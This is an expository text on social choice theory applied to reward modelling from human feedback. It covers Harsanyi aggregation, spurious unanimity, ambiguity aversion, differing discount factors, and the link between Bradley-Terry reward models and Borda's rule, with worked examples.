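Averages and Choquet integrals need grades whose differences are meaningful, and people's choices between gambles can supply such grades. Suppose evaluator 1, who ranks the answers A, B, C from best to worst, can have either B for certain or a gamble that gives A with probability $p$ and C otherwise. They take the gamble if $p$ is close to 1 and B if $p$ is close to 0. At some value in between, say $p = 2/3$, they are indifferent. If we set A's utility to 1 and C's to 0, B's utility must be 2/3, because that is the gamble's expected utility.

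John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that an evaluator whose preferences between gambles meet four conditions acts as if maximising the expected value of a utility function $U$. The evaluator must be able to compare any two gambles, and the comparisons must be transitive. Mixing two gambles with the same third one, in the same proportions, must never change their order. No outcome can be so good or so bad that even the smallest chance of it outweighs everything else. The only other functions that represent these preferences in this way have the form $aU + b$, with $a$ positive. Choices between gambles therefore give each evaluator a cardinal utility, but no way to compare it with anyone else's.

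### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955, John Harsanyi asked what follows if society's preferences between gambles meet the same conditions. He assumed that society respects unanimity in two ways: it is indifferent between two gambles if everyone is, and it prefers one if somebody does and nobody prefers the other. As Mongin and Pivato explain in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, society's utility $W$ for any gamble $p$ must then be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, with positive weights $a_i$ and a constant $b$:

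$$W(p) = a_1U_1(p) + \dots + a_nU_n(p) + b.$$

The proof begins with two gambles that give every evaluator the same expected utility. Everyone is indifferent between them, so society is too. Society's utility therefore depends only on the list of individual expected utilities. Mixing two gambles in some proportion mixes each individual's expected utility, and society's, in the same proportion. Only a weighted sum plus a constant behaves this way. The second part of the unanimity condition then allows the weights to be positive.

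But the theorem doesn't determine the weights. Suppose evaluators 2 and 3 have the same utilities as evaluator 1, while evaluators 4 and 5 have utilities of 0 for A, 1 for B and 1/4 for C. If each of the first three has weight $w$ and each of the other two has weight 1, A scores $3w$, B scores $2w + 2$ and C scores 1/2. B always beats C, as unanimity requires. A comes first if $w$ is above 2, second if it is between 1/6 and 2, and last if it is below 1/6. All of these rankings satisfy Harsanyi's conditions. To choose between them, the developer has to decide how much a gain to one evaluator counts against a loss to another, and the evaluators' choices between gambles contain no information about this.

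The effect of equal weights depends on the units of utility, so they are not a neutral choice. Here each evaluator's utilities run from 0 to 1, so equal weights assume that the gap between the best and worst outcomes matters equally to everyone. Harsanyi later proposed choosing the units so that all the weights are equal. Mongin and Pivato object that nothing in the theorem justifies this, since a suitable change of units can make any positive weights equal.

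In another argument for equal weights, Harsanyi has an impartial observer imagine an equal chance of being anyone in society, with that person's preferences. The observer averages everyone's utilities, which requires already knowing how living with one person's preferences compares with living with another's.

Amartya Sen also objected that these utilities may not measure how strongly people feel. Someone who prefers $500 to an even chance of $1,000 or nothing has a utility function in which the first $500 adds more than the second. The person may value the first $500 more, or may just dislike gambling. Mongin and Pivato agree that the theorem doesn't rule out a dislike of gambling as the explanation. They add that critics shouldn't conclude from this that such utilities can't measure strength of preference, because further assumptions could give the utilities that meaning.

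A weighted sum also gives no credit for sharing chances fairly. Suppose two evaluators each value their own favourite answer at 1 and the other's favourite at 0. With equal weights, a policy that always gives the first evaluator's favourite scores the same as one that tosses a coin between the two. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that society should prefer the coin toss in cases like this, because it gives both people a chance.

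### Agreement for opposite reasons

Harsanyi assumed that everyone uses the same probabilities. This is reasonable for a coin toss or for the known probabilities in a trained policy, but less so when evaluators judge an AI agent's plan whose result depends on facts nobody knows. Leonard Savage showed in 1954 that someone whose choices meet certain conditions acts as if they had a utility function and their own probabilities. Two people who meet these conditions can have quite different probabilities.

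Suppose two evaluators judge an action whose effects depend on whether the world is in state $s$ or $t$. Doing nothing is worth 0 to both.

| | Utility in $s$ | Utility in $t$ | Probability given to $s$ | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First evaluator | 1 | −1.2 | 0.9 | 0.78 |
| Second evaluator | −1.2 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.78 |
| Total | −0.2 | −0.2 | | |

Both evaluators want the action because each expects to be the one who gains. But the total is −0.2 in either state, so if society weights them equally, it should prefer doing nothing, whatever it believes about the states. The unanimity condition instead requires society to prefer the action.

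*Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015) uses the term "spurious unanimity" for cases where evaluators agree on a choice because their disagreements about what is good and about what is likely cancel out. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing, which is fatal, at −5. If each is 85 percent sure of winning, the duel has an expected value of 0.1 for each, so both prefer it to backing down.

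People can also agree on a voting rule for opposite reasons. In an example from *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025), some voters want a proposal to pass and others want it to fail. Each side believes that more than two thirds of the voters agree with it, so everyone supports a two-thirds rule.

Giving people unequal weights doesn't solve the general problem. Mongin proved in 1995 that if two people have different utilities and different probabilities, but agree on the order of at least one pair of options, a combined ranking that meets Savage's conditions cannot respect every preference they share.

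To see why, note that unanimity again makes society's value for an action a weighted sum of the individuals' expected utilities. With equal weights and the probabilities in the table, an outcome $x$ contributes

$$0.9\,u_1(x) + 0.1\,u_2(x) \quad \text{in state } s, \qquad 0.1\,u_1(x) + 0.9\,u_2(x) \quad \text{in state } t.$$

In state $s$, society would judge outcomes mainly by the first evaluator's tastes, and in state $t$ mainly by the second's. Savage's conditions require one utility function that applies in both states, so the sum violates them. If the two evaluators had the same probabilities, their utilities would be mixed in the same proportions in both states, and Harsanyi's theorem would apply. If they had the same utilities, society could keep those and average the probabilities. With more than two evaluators, a few other combinations also work.

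Society could instead let its judgment of outcomes vary with the state. Mongin argued against this in 1998, because no one could then work out society's probabilities from its choices alone. This approach would also give more influence in each state to whoever had thought that state more likely, which is an odd way to decide whose tastes count.

### Unanimity where beliefs agree

Gilboa and colleagues apply unanimity only to options for which everyone agrees on the probability of each outcome. This includes a coin toss but not the action in the table, because the evaluators disagree about how likely $s$ is. For the options included, the condition requires only that society be indifferent when everyone is. It holds exactly when society's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities and its probabilities are a weighted sum of individual probabilities, with weights that add up to 1. Making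 all the weights positive requires further conditions. The weights on utilities can differ from the weights on probabilities.

The condition affects probabilities because people can bet on events. If everyone gives an event a probability of one half, they are all indifferent between winning a prize if it happens and winning the same prize if it doesn't. Society must then be indifferent too, so it must also give the event a probability of one half. Gilboa and colleagues extend this argument to all events. In the example, equal weights give each state a probability of one half, and the action is worth −0.2 in total, so society rejects it.

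Averaging probabilities can lose information, however. Mongin and Pivato give an example that we can picture as a machine with one faulty part. Two evaluators both start with a 49 percent chance that the fault is in part 1, 2 percent that it is in part 2 and 49 percent that it is in part 3. The first evaluator then tests part 3 and finds that it works, and the second finds the same for part 1. An AI agent can repair parts 1 and 3 together, or part 2 alone. Each evaluator now gives the first plan a 96 percent chance of success. They agree on the probability of every outcome and want the same thing, so the restricted condition still applies and society must choose the first plan. But the two tests together prove that the fault is in part 2, which has only a 4 percent chance when the evaluators' probabilities are averaged.

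Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, reply that one condition shouldn't settle both what society values and what it believes, because the first is an ethical question and the second a question of evidence. They therefore apply unanimity only to bets on events about which people with very different beliefs almost agree. Two people may disagree a lot about tomorrow's temperature, but if their probabilities vary smoothly, they will hardly disagree about whether its sixth decimal digit is even. Both their probabilities get closer to one half for later digits.

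Under some technical conditions, respecting unanimity in the limit of such bets is enough to make society's utility a weighted sum of individual utilities. This requirement doesn't restrict society's probabilities, so the developer can pool the two test results. *Social Preference Under Twofold Uncertainty* (Mongin and Pivato, 2016) also separates objective from subjective uncertainty, using weaker forms of unanimity. None of these approaches determines the weights.

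Asking evaluators only about outcomes may not avoid these problems. Mongin and Pivato report an objection by Hild, Jeffrey and Risse that an outcome in one description is an uncertain prospect in a more detailed one. For example, an answer that recommends a treatment is an outcome if evaluators judge the text, but an uncertain prospect if they judge what happens to the patient. A society that looks only at outcomes may therefore change its preference each time someone describes them in more detail.

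### Evaluators who are averse to uncertainty

Some people don't have a single probability for an event and prefer bets with known odds, as in Ellsberg's urns. One model gives each person a set of probabilities and assumes they judge an option by its lowest expected utility over that set. Their evaluations can be impossible to combine even if their sets of probabilities are identical.

Suppose one evaluator values outcome X at 1 and outcome Y at 0, and a second values X at 0 and Y at 1. Both think the probability of some event lies between 1/4 and 3/4. A bet gives X if the event happens and Y otherwise. The first evaluator fears that the probability is 1/4 and the second fears that it is 3/4, so each values the bet at 0.25. Each values a fair coin toss between X and Y at 0.5, so both prefer the coin toss. But X and Y have the same total utility, so a society that weights the two evaluators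 equally has no reason to prefer the coin toss to the bet.

*Aggregating Tastes, Beliefs, and Attitudes under Uncertainty* (Danan, Gajdos and colleagues, 2014) calls this spurious hedging. Both evaluators want the coin as protection, but against opposite dangers. Similar examples exist for any positive weights.

Gajdos, Tallon and Vergnaud (2007), in *Representation and aggregation of preferences under uncertainty*, consider a large class of preferences, including those represented by Choquet integrals. They prove that if society's preferences belong to the same class and respect unanimity, an evaluator who is averse to uncertainty gets either no weight or all of it. The remedy for differing beliefs doesn't help, since the beliefs in the example are already the same.

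Zuber (2015), in *Harsanyi’s theorem without the sure-thing principle*, reaches a similar conclusion from weaker assumptions about preferences. Individuals and society must have complete, transitive and continuous preferences, maximise expected utility when probabilities are known, and prefer one option to another if it is at least as good in every state and better in some. Society must also respect unanimity. These requirements are compatible only if individuals and society all maximise expected utility with the same probabilities.

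Zuber also assumes that for each person there are two gambles with known odds where that person prefers one and everyone else is indifferent. With five evaluators, this requires at least six outcomes, so it can't hold if they judge gambles over only A, B and C. It can still hold for a smaller group of them, and the impossibility then applies within that group.

There are several ways to avoid this problem. If all the evaluators have the same preferences when probabilities are known, Gajdos and colleagues find that a weighted sum can combine their different attitudes to uncertainty. If those preferences differ, society can still add up the values that evaluators give to each option, but it may then fail to choose an option that is better in every state. In the example, it would value the bet at 0.25 on average, although both possible outcomes are worth 0.5. This seems a serious drawback in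 a rule meant to represent reasonable people.

Danan and colleagues weaken the unanimity condition instead. In one version, a preference counts only if the evaluator would hold it under every probability they consider possible. Neither evaluator's preference for the coin counts, because each would prefer the bet under favourable odds. Society can then give every evaluator positive weight if their sets of probability distributions have at least one distribution in common, and society's own set must lie within that overlap.

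If the evaluators share no probability distribution, Danan and colleagues also restrict the condition to options where everyone has the same tastes over the possible outcomes. In the running example, all five evaluators prefer B to C, so this version covers any choice in which B and C are the only possible results. Society can then combine people with entirely different beliefs, using any set of weighted averages of their probabilities. But this version doesn't directly cover options that might lead to A.

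*When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (Nakamura, 2025) shows that even a small difference in beliefs can prevent society from respecting all unanimous preferences while giving everyone weight. In its model, people can regard some probabilities as more plausible than others, and society can do both only if some distribution is among the most plausible for everyone. If one evaluator finds a probability of 0.50 most plausible and another finds 0.51 most plausible, a society that respects all unanimous preferences must ignore one of them, however similar their views are otherwise.

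Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, consider evaluators who withhold judgment. They examine a rule that society may not call one option at least as good as another when no individual does. In their example, a reform gives Ann 30 in one state and −70 in the other, and gives Bob the reverse. The status quo gives both of them 0. Both think each state's probability could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. Each person's expected payoff from the reform is 10 at the probability most favorable to them, so neither calls the status quo at least as good as the reform. Under the rule, society cannot call it that either, even though Ann and Bob's combined payoff from the reform is −40 in either state.

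Respecting withheld judgments in this way forces society to ignore some people's tastes unless everyone has the same single probability distribution. Kurata and Nakamura therefore restrict the condition to cases where tastes coincide. Suppose a reform gives Ann and Bob 30 each in the first state and −70 each in the second, so it is worthwhile only if the first state's probability is at least 0.7. Ann's probabilities for that state range from 0.6 to 0.8 and Bob's from 0.2 to 0.3, so neither endorses the reform. The rule of Danan and colleagues would allow society to use 0.8 alone and adopt the reform. Kurata and Nakamura rule this out by requiring that, whichever probability is picked from each person's set, society's set include some weighted average of those picked. A companion paper, *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026), studies withheld judgments when the probabilities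 are known.

### Evaluators who discount the future differently

A similar problem arises when evaluators disagree about how much the future matters. In reinforcement learning, an agent usually receives a reward at each step that depends only on its current state and action. Researchers call such a reward Markovian. A discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less: with $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward one step later is worth 90 percent as much. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, shows that no Markovian reward can consistently combine objectives with different discount factors. The objectives may belong to different people or to one person. He assumes the following:

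- Each individual objective and the combined one follow expected utility.
- Each is dynamically consistent, so a plan for tomorrow that looks better today still looks better tomorrow.
- If all the individual objectives are indifferent between two options, so is the combined one.
- The method handles any set of individual objectives, and each has some influence.
- Preferences about the future depend on the current state but not on how the agent reached it.

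By Harsanyi's theorem, the combined value is a weighted sum with fixed weights $w_1$ and $w_2$. By dynamic consistency, the value of a plan is the reward now plus the discounted value of what follows. Take two plans that begin with the same action, and let $\Delta_i$ be how much more objective $i$ values the first plan from the next step onward. The reward for the shared action cancels out. The combined difference today, calculated in two ways, must satisfy

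$$w_1\gamma_1\Delta_1 + w_2\gamma_2\Delta_2 = \gamma\,(w_1\Delta_1 + w_2\Delta_2),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor of the combined objective. If the plans differ only for the second objective, $\Delta_1 = 0$ and so $\gamma = \gamma_2$. If they differ only for the first, $\gamma = \gamma_1$. Both can be true only if the two discount factors are equal.

Pitis illustrates the problem using an agent that can work or play at each step. Play earns 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work earns 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. The table shows the sum of the two values for each plan.

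| Plan | Combined value today |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But if the agent makes the same calculation every day, it will always play, which is the worst plan in the table.

The agent can avoid this by multiplying each objective's weight by its discount factor after every step. After one step, play has a weight of 0.5 and work a weight of 0.9. Working from then on is worth 2.70, while playing once more before working is worth 2.68, so the agent starts work as planned. This makes the reward depend on the past, but the agent has to remember only one extra number per objective.

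The weights drift here for much the same reason as with differing beliefs, where each evaluator's influence depended on the probability they had given to a state. Pitis cites 2018 work by Desai, Critch and Russell on an AI system that strikes a bargain between people with different beliefs. He objects that when the system knows more than those people do, the bargain is worse for society than it could be.

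Consistency over time leaves the less patient objective with almost no influence. After ten steps, the weight on play is less than 0.3 percent of the weight on work. If the objectives belong to two people, the agent soon serves only one of them, even though it is following a plan that balanced their interests at the start. Pitis also worries that the agent would always follow the preferences of the first moment, even if people's preferences later changed. He suggests gradually returning the weights to what they would be if the agent started afresh. In one calculation, where preferences shift towards occasional play, a slow return leads the agent to play once, work for 50 steps and then play every tenth step. Judged by the preferences of the first step, this plan has a value of 3.198 out of a possible 3.200.

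The result matters most for agents that receive a separate reward at each step. A reward model that scores a whole conversation can consider earlier turns, so it need not be Markovian in this sense.

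## A reward model fitted to everyone's pooled comparisons

Developers collect choices between two answers more often than grades or choices between gambles. If they pool everyone's choices and fit one reward model to them, under ideal conditions the fitting procedure follows a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in eighteenth-century France.

### From the Bradley–Terry loss to Borda's rule

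The Bradley–Terry model gives each answer $x$ a reward $r(x)$ and assumes that an evaluator prefers $x$ to $y$ with probability $\sigma(r(x)-r(y))$, where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the logistic function. This probability is 0.5 if the rewards are equal and 0.88 if $r(x)$ is 2 higher than $r(y)$. Each time an evaluator chooses $x$ over $y$, the training loss grows by $-\log \sigma(r(x)-r(y))$, which is close to zero if the model gave that choice a probability near 1 and large if it gave it a probability near 0.

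Suppose that the developer has unlimited data and draws both answers in each comparison independently from the same distribution $D$. Suppose also that the reward model can give every answer any score at all, which real reward models can't quite do, as the next section discusses. For one prompt, the loss is then

$$L(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x,y \sim D}\big[P(x \succ y)\,\log \sigma(r(x)-r(y))\big],$$

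where $P(x \succ y)$ is again the share of evaluators who prefer $x$ to $y$. The Borda score of an answer is its average share of the vote against an answer drawn from $D$:

$$\text{Borda}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim D}\big[P(x \succ y)\big].$$

A draw of $x$ itself counts as half a win. The theorem is that the rewards with the lowest loss rank the answers by Borda score.

The proof, which Halpern and colleagues set out, begins with the terms of the loss that involve $x$ and one other answer $y$. If we raise $r(x)$ slightly, these terms change at the rate

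$$\sigma(r(x)-r(y)) - P(x \succ y),$$

which is the share of votes that the model predicts for $x$ minus the share that $x$ really gets. At the minimum, no small change in $r(x)$ can lower the loss, so these differences must average to zero over all the answers $y$. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim D}\big[\sigma(r(x)-r(y))\big] = \text{Borda}(x).$$

The model correctly predicts each answer's average share of the vote, although it may be wrong about every pair. Let $f(t) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim D}[\sigma(t - r(y))]$ be the average share the model would predict for an answer with reward $t$. This function is strictly increasing, and $\text{Borda}(x) = f(r(x))$ for every answer $x$, so one answer has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

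The loss has no minimum if everyone prefers every answer in one group to every answer in another, because, as with comonotonic evaluators, widening the gap between the two groups' rewards always lowers the loss. Developers can prevent this by adding a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_x r(x)^2$ for large rewards. When all answers are equally likely to appear in the comparisons, the ranking still follows Borda, because the penalty adds a multiple of $r(x)$ to the left side of the equation, which therefore still rises with $r(x)$.

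Most of this is much older than language models. According to *A continuous rating method for preferential voting* (2008), Ernst Zermelo devised the method in 1929 and others later rediscovered it. He wanted to rate tournament players. His algorithm for computing the ratings still works, though *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) notes that it can be slow and studies a faster variant. Halpern and colleagues find the equation for average shares in Zermelo's paper, Bradley and Terry's of 1952, and Ford's of 1957. These earlier authors assumed that each player had one true strength, so they treated upsets as luck.

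The theorem doesn't need that assumption, since the shares $P(x \succ y)$ can come from people who want different things. Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues stated the theorem in nearly its present form in *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking* (2009). Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell applied it to training from human feedback in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023).

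### Why B beats A

In the running example, evaluators 1, 2 and 3 rank the answers A, B, C, and evaluators 4 and 5 rank them B, C, A. If the three answers are equally likely to appear, the Borda scores, counting only comparisons between different answers, are 0.6 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.2 for C. The fitted rewards are 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C. B comes first, although three of the five evaluators prefer A to B.

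| Comparison | Actual share | Share the fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| A over C | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| B over C | 1.00 | 0.82 |

The model wrongly predicts that most people prefer B to A. But its two predictions for A average 0.60, as they should, and its predictions for B average 0.70.

If the developer removes C, A gets 0.6 and B gets 0.4, so A wins. B won when C was in the data because everyone prefers B to C, while two evaluators prefer C to A. Removing C changes the winner even though nobody has changed their mind about A and B, which breaks Arrow's independence condition.

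The rule makes a comparison between people, even though the developer never asked how strongly anyone felt. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that an answer's Borda score is its percentile rank among the sampled answers, averaged across evaluators. Moving up one place therefore counts the same for everybody. If three evaluators put A one place above B and two put B two places above A, B wins by four places to three. This is a kind of unit comparability in which the unit is a place in the ranking. The developer adopts it without evidence that a place is worth the same to each person.

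Evaluators can also exploit the rule. If evaluators 1 and 2 pretend to prefer C to B, B's score falls to 0.5 and A wins, as they want. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this weakness of Borda's rule, long known in elections, also affects reward models.

### The choice of sampled answers

Removing C is an extreme case of a more general effect. Let $q_C$ be the probability that a sampled answer is C. Counting a draw of the same answer as half a win, we get

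$$\text{Borda}(A) - \text{Borda}(B) = 0.1 - 0.5\,q_C.$$

A ranks above B exactly when C makes up less than a fifth of the sampled answers. A developer can therefore change the order of the good answers by including many poor ones in the comparisons.

The model in training usually writes the answers, so the sample also changes as training proceeds. Suppose the developer trains on the rewards above with $\beta = 1$, starting from a policy that gives each answer a probability of one third. The new policy gives A a probability of 0.38, B 0.51 and C 0.11. If the developer samples fresh answers from this policy and asks the same evaluators, whose opinions have not changed, C's share is below a fifth and the new reward model ranks A first.

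Direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model, depends on the sample in the same way. The Stanford textbook chapter *Aggregation* explains that the method favours answers with a high Borda score, measured against answers from the starting model. It describes the increase in an answer's probability as proportional to that score, but a higher score guarantees only a larger increase. In the example, the factors by which training multiplies the probabilities of A, B and C are in the ratio 3.5 to 4.7 to 1, while their Borda scores are in the ratio 3 to 3.5 to 1.

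All this assumes that the two answers in a comparison are independent draws. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026), a paper on ranking AI models from pairwise votes, warns that the link to Borda can fail if some pairs get more votes than others. If nobody in the running example compares B with C, the fit gives them the same reward, because two of the five evaluators prefer B to A and two prefer C to A. Yet all five would choose B over C if asked. If instead the developer collects more than twice as many comparisons of A with B as of any other pair, A comes first. The Stanford chapter mentions that companies may collect extra comparisons of long or controversial answers, which would have similar effects. It adds that the result also depends on which people judge which pairs.

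### Near-duplicate answers

A language model often writes the same answer in slightly different words, and these paraphrases can easily distort the sample. If the developer adds three paraphrases of A to the running example, C's share falls from a third to a sixth, and A wins. Adding three paraphrases of B instead has the same effect, because A is then compared with more versions of B, and a majority prefers A to each of them.

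In voting theory, a rule is independent of clones if adding a copy of a candidate doesn't change the result. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, adapt this idea to answers that are almost the same. They describe each answer by a list of numbers, such as the embedding that a language model computes for a text, and measure the distance between two answers' lists. A method is robust to approximate clones if, for every set of answers $M$ and every $\delta > 0$, there is an $\varepsilon > 0$ with the following property. Whenever the developer adds a new answer $x'$ within distance $\varepsilon$ of some answer $x$ in $M$, the old rewards $r$ and the new rewards $r'$ satisfy

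$$|r'(x) - r'(x')| \le \delta \quad \text{and} \quad |r'(z) - r(z)| \le \delta \;\text{ for every } z \text{ in } M.$$

The two near-copies must get nearly the same reward, and the other rewards may not change much. The definition applies when the data give the true share of evaluators who prefer each option in every pair, so it doesn't cover changes that come from having more data.

Procaccia and colleagues prove that the standard loss with a penalty for large rewards fails this test. They repair it by giving each answer a weight $w(x)$, the fraction of the space of all possible answers that lies closer to $x$ than to any other sampled answer. The weighted loss is

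$$-\sum_{x,y \in M} w(x)\,w(y)\,P(x \succ y)\,\log\sigma(r(x)-r(y)) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{x \in M} w(x)\,r(x)^2.$$

In one example, the space of answers is a square with sides of length 1, and there are answers at three of its corners. The answer at the corner between the other two gets a weight of 0.25, and the other two get 0.375 each. A near-copy of one of those two is then added a tenth of a side away from it. The original and its copy have weights of 0.025 and 0.395, or 0.42 together, and the other answers lose only a little. The closer the copy is to the original, the closer their combined weight is to 0.375. If similar answers also appeal to each evaluator to a similar degree, the loss and the rewards barely change.

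The weighted method ranks answers by a weighted Borda score, in which beating an unusual answer counts for more than beating one of many paraphrases. In the running example, A still wins exactly when C's weight is below a fifth, but that weight now depends on how much of the answer space C represents rather than how often the model wrote it. The developer has to choose the space and the measure of distance, and there may be no natural choice. Most points in a space of embeddings probably don't correspond to any sensible text.

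Procaccia and colleagues tried the method on a single prompt, "Describe Paris". OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and played three types of evaluator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the standard loss, descriptions about romance had the highest average reward, but art overtook romance when the researchers added near-duplicates. With the weighted loss, the averages hardly changed. The experiment shows that near-duplicates can affect rewards with realistic text, but no people took part, and the researchers say it doesn't show how common the problem is in practice.

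### Arguments for and against Borda's rule

The usual argument for the rule is that it rewards answers many people find acceptable. In the running example, nobody ranks B last, while evaluators 4 and 5 rank A last. A developer who will release one model to everyone may reasonably prefer B.

Maskin (2024) gives a more theoretical defence in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*. He argues that Arrow's independence condition is too strict because it prevents a rule from using evidence about strength of preference, such as the fact that evaluators 4 and 5 rank C between B and A. Suppose we know that someone's utilities for three answers are 10, 4 and 0, but not which answer has which. If they rank C between A and B, the gap between A and B must be 10. If they rank C above or below both, the gap is 4 or 6. Maskin proves that the expected gap is always larger when the third option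 is in between, if we have no advance information that distinguishes the options.

He therefore proposes a weaker condition. The collective ranking of $x$ and $y$ must stay the same if every evaluator still ranks the two in the same order and still puts the same number of other answers between them. Maskin then shows that Borda's rule is the only continuous rule that satisfies this condition along with some milder ones:

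- The rule works for all possible orderings.
- It treats all evaluators alike and all answers alike.
- If $x$ rises relative to $y$ in someone's ranking, $x$ doesn't fall relative to $y$ in the collective ranking, and it moves ahead if the two were tied.
- If several separate groups of evaluators produce the same strict collective ranking, its top answer also comes first when the groups combine.

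Maskin's condition keeps what he considers the main benefit of Arrow's, protection against spoilers. A spoiler is a candidate who takes first-place votes from a similar candidate and so lets a third win. C isn't a spoiler in this sense, since nobody ranks it first.

This is a good reason to let C's position count when the developer knows nothing else about the answers, but it is less convincing when a language model wrote them. Ten paraphrases of C between B and A would count as ten times the evidence of a wide gap, although they contain no more evidence than one. A developer who can see that they are paraphrases has information that distinguishes the answers, so Maskin's assumption fails. The weighted loss would help in this case.

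Halpern and colleagues report the common objection that Borda's rule favours bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike. Suppose half the evaluators rank four answers X, M, J, Y from best to worst, and the other half rank them Y, M, J, X. M has a Borda score of 2/3, X and Y have 1/2 each, and J has 1/3. M wins although it is nobody's favourite, but only because the sample includes J, which everyone ranks below M. Without J, the other three answers tie. Pooled comparisons are therefore most likely to favour inoffensive answers when the sample contains many poor ones.

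The rule also doesn't reliably avoid divisive answers. If one evaluator ranks three answers Y, X, Z and another ranks them Z, X, Y, then X is the second choice of both. If they instead rank them X, Y, Z and Z, Y, X, then X is one person's favourite and the other's last choice. Every pair splits evenly in both cases, so X has the same Borda score. No method that uses only the share of votes for each pair can distinguish the two cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues use an example of this kind to prove that, among rules that award points for places in a ranking, Borda's is essentially the only one a developer can compute from these shares. The later section on welfare covers another objection, that Borda can choose an answer with low average utility.

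### Experiments with hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects a judgment but that the reward model doesn't receive as input, such as the evaluator's identity or the instructions the evaluator followed. The theorem about Borda applies to both.

In a small simulation, each option had a number from 0 to 1. If the number was below 0.8, the option's utility equaled it. Above that, the utility was either twice the number or zero, with equal chances. The fitted scores closely followed the Borda scores and differed from the average utilities, as the theorem predicts.

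Their main experiment, from 2023, used Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. For half of its comparisons, evaluators had chosen the more helpful and honest answer, and for the other half the less harmful one. At first, the reward models could predict from the prompt which instruction applied, since most prompts in the harmlessness half were meant to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers therefore had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data using the opposite instruction. When GPT-3.5 was given the same instruction as the original evaluators, its labels matched theirs 63 percent of the time.

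They then fine-tuned reward models from Meta's 7-billion-parameter language model Llama 2. They tested the reward models on jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. The jailbreak rate is the share of these prompts for which the reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one. For ordinary prompts, they measured how often the reward models gave the higher score to the answer people judged more helpful.

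| Reward model | Training data | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution of scores, using its average | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution of scores, using a very low score | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last two rows show distributional preference learning, a method the researchers propose. The reward model outputs a range of possible scores for each answer, with a probability for each. A wide range indicates that hidden context affects how people judge the answer. By using a score near the bottom of the range, the developer avoids answers that are good by one standard and terrible by another. Using this lower score cut the jailbreak rate to about half that of the standard model trained on both kinds of data, with slightly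 lower accuracy on helpfulness. A second version of the method, which describes the range by a mean and a variance, had a jailbreak rate of 20.3 percent.

The method also detected the mixture of instructions. For the version in the table, differences between answers accounted for 63 percent of the variation in scores with the helpfulness data, 53 percent with the harmlessness data, and 41 percent with both.

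The experiment shows that pooling judgments made under different instructions can produce a reward model that often prefers harmful answers. It is weaker evidence about Borda in particular, because almost any compromise between the two instructions would have a jailbreak rate between those of the separate models. The models are also small and now old, and a language model supplied many of the labels. Researchers have since tried other ways to represent disagreement. Halpern and colleagues describe a 2025 method by four of them, which fits a small set of reward models that together reproduce how opinion divides on each pair.

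### Majority labels and other loss functions

A developer who has several judgments for each pair can replace them with a single label for the majority's choice before fitting the reward model. Every share $P(x \succ y)$ above one half then becomes 1 and every share below it becomes 0, so an answer's Borda score becomes the fraction of other answers that it beats by majority. This changes the voting rule to Copeland's, which ranks answers by the number of majority contests they win. In the running example, A now comes first because it beats both other answers by three votes to two, while B beats only C and C beats nothing.

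Majority labels discard the size of each majority, so a vote of three to two counts as much as a unanimous one. In this example, they also form a consistent ranking, so the gaps between the rewards depend mainly on the penalty for large ones.

The rule changes completely only if the majority in each panel matches the majority in the whole population. Suppose a large population is split in the same proportions as the five evaluators, and a new random panel judges a pair each time it appears. With panels of three, the majority prefers A to B in 65 percent of panels. A's Borda score rises only to 0.65 and B's falls only to 0.68, so B still wins. With panels of five, A gets 0.68 and B gets 0.66, so A wins. With one evaluator per pair, taking a majority changes nothing. A developer could therefore switch from one rule to another just by hiring more evaluators per pair.

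*Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) proposes choosing the rule openly through the loss function. The table gives the loss when an evaluator chooses $x$ over $y$, where $\Delta = r(x)-r(y)$ and $\tau$, $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are positive settings.

| Loss function | Loss for one choice | Intended rule |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | $\log(1+e^{-\Delta})$ | Borda |
| Soft Kemeny | $\sigma(-\Delta/\tau)$ | Kemeny |
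| Soft Copeland | $-\tanh\big[\beta\big(\sigma(\Delta/\tau)-\tfrac12\big)\big] + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\Delta^2$ | Copeland |

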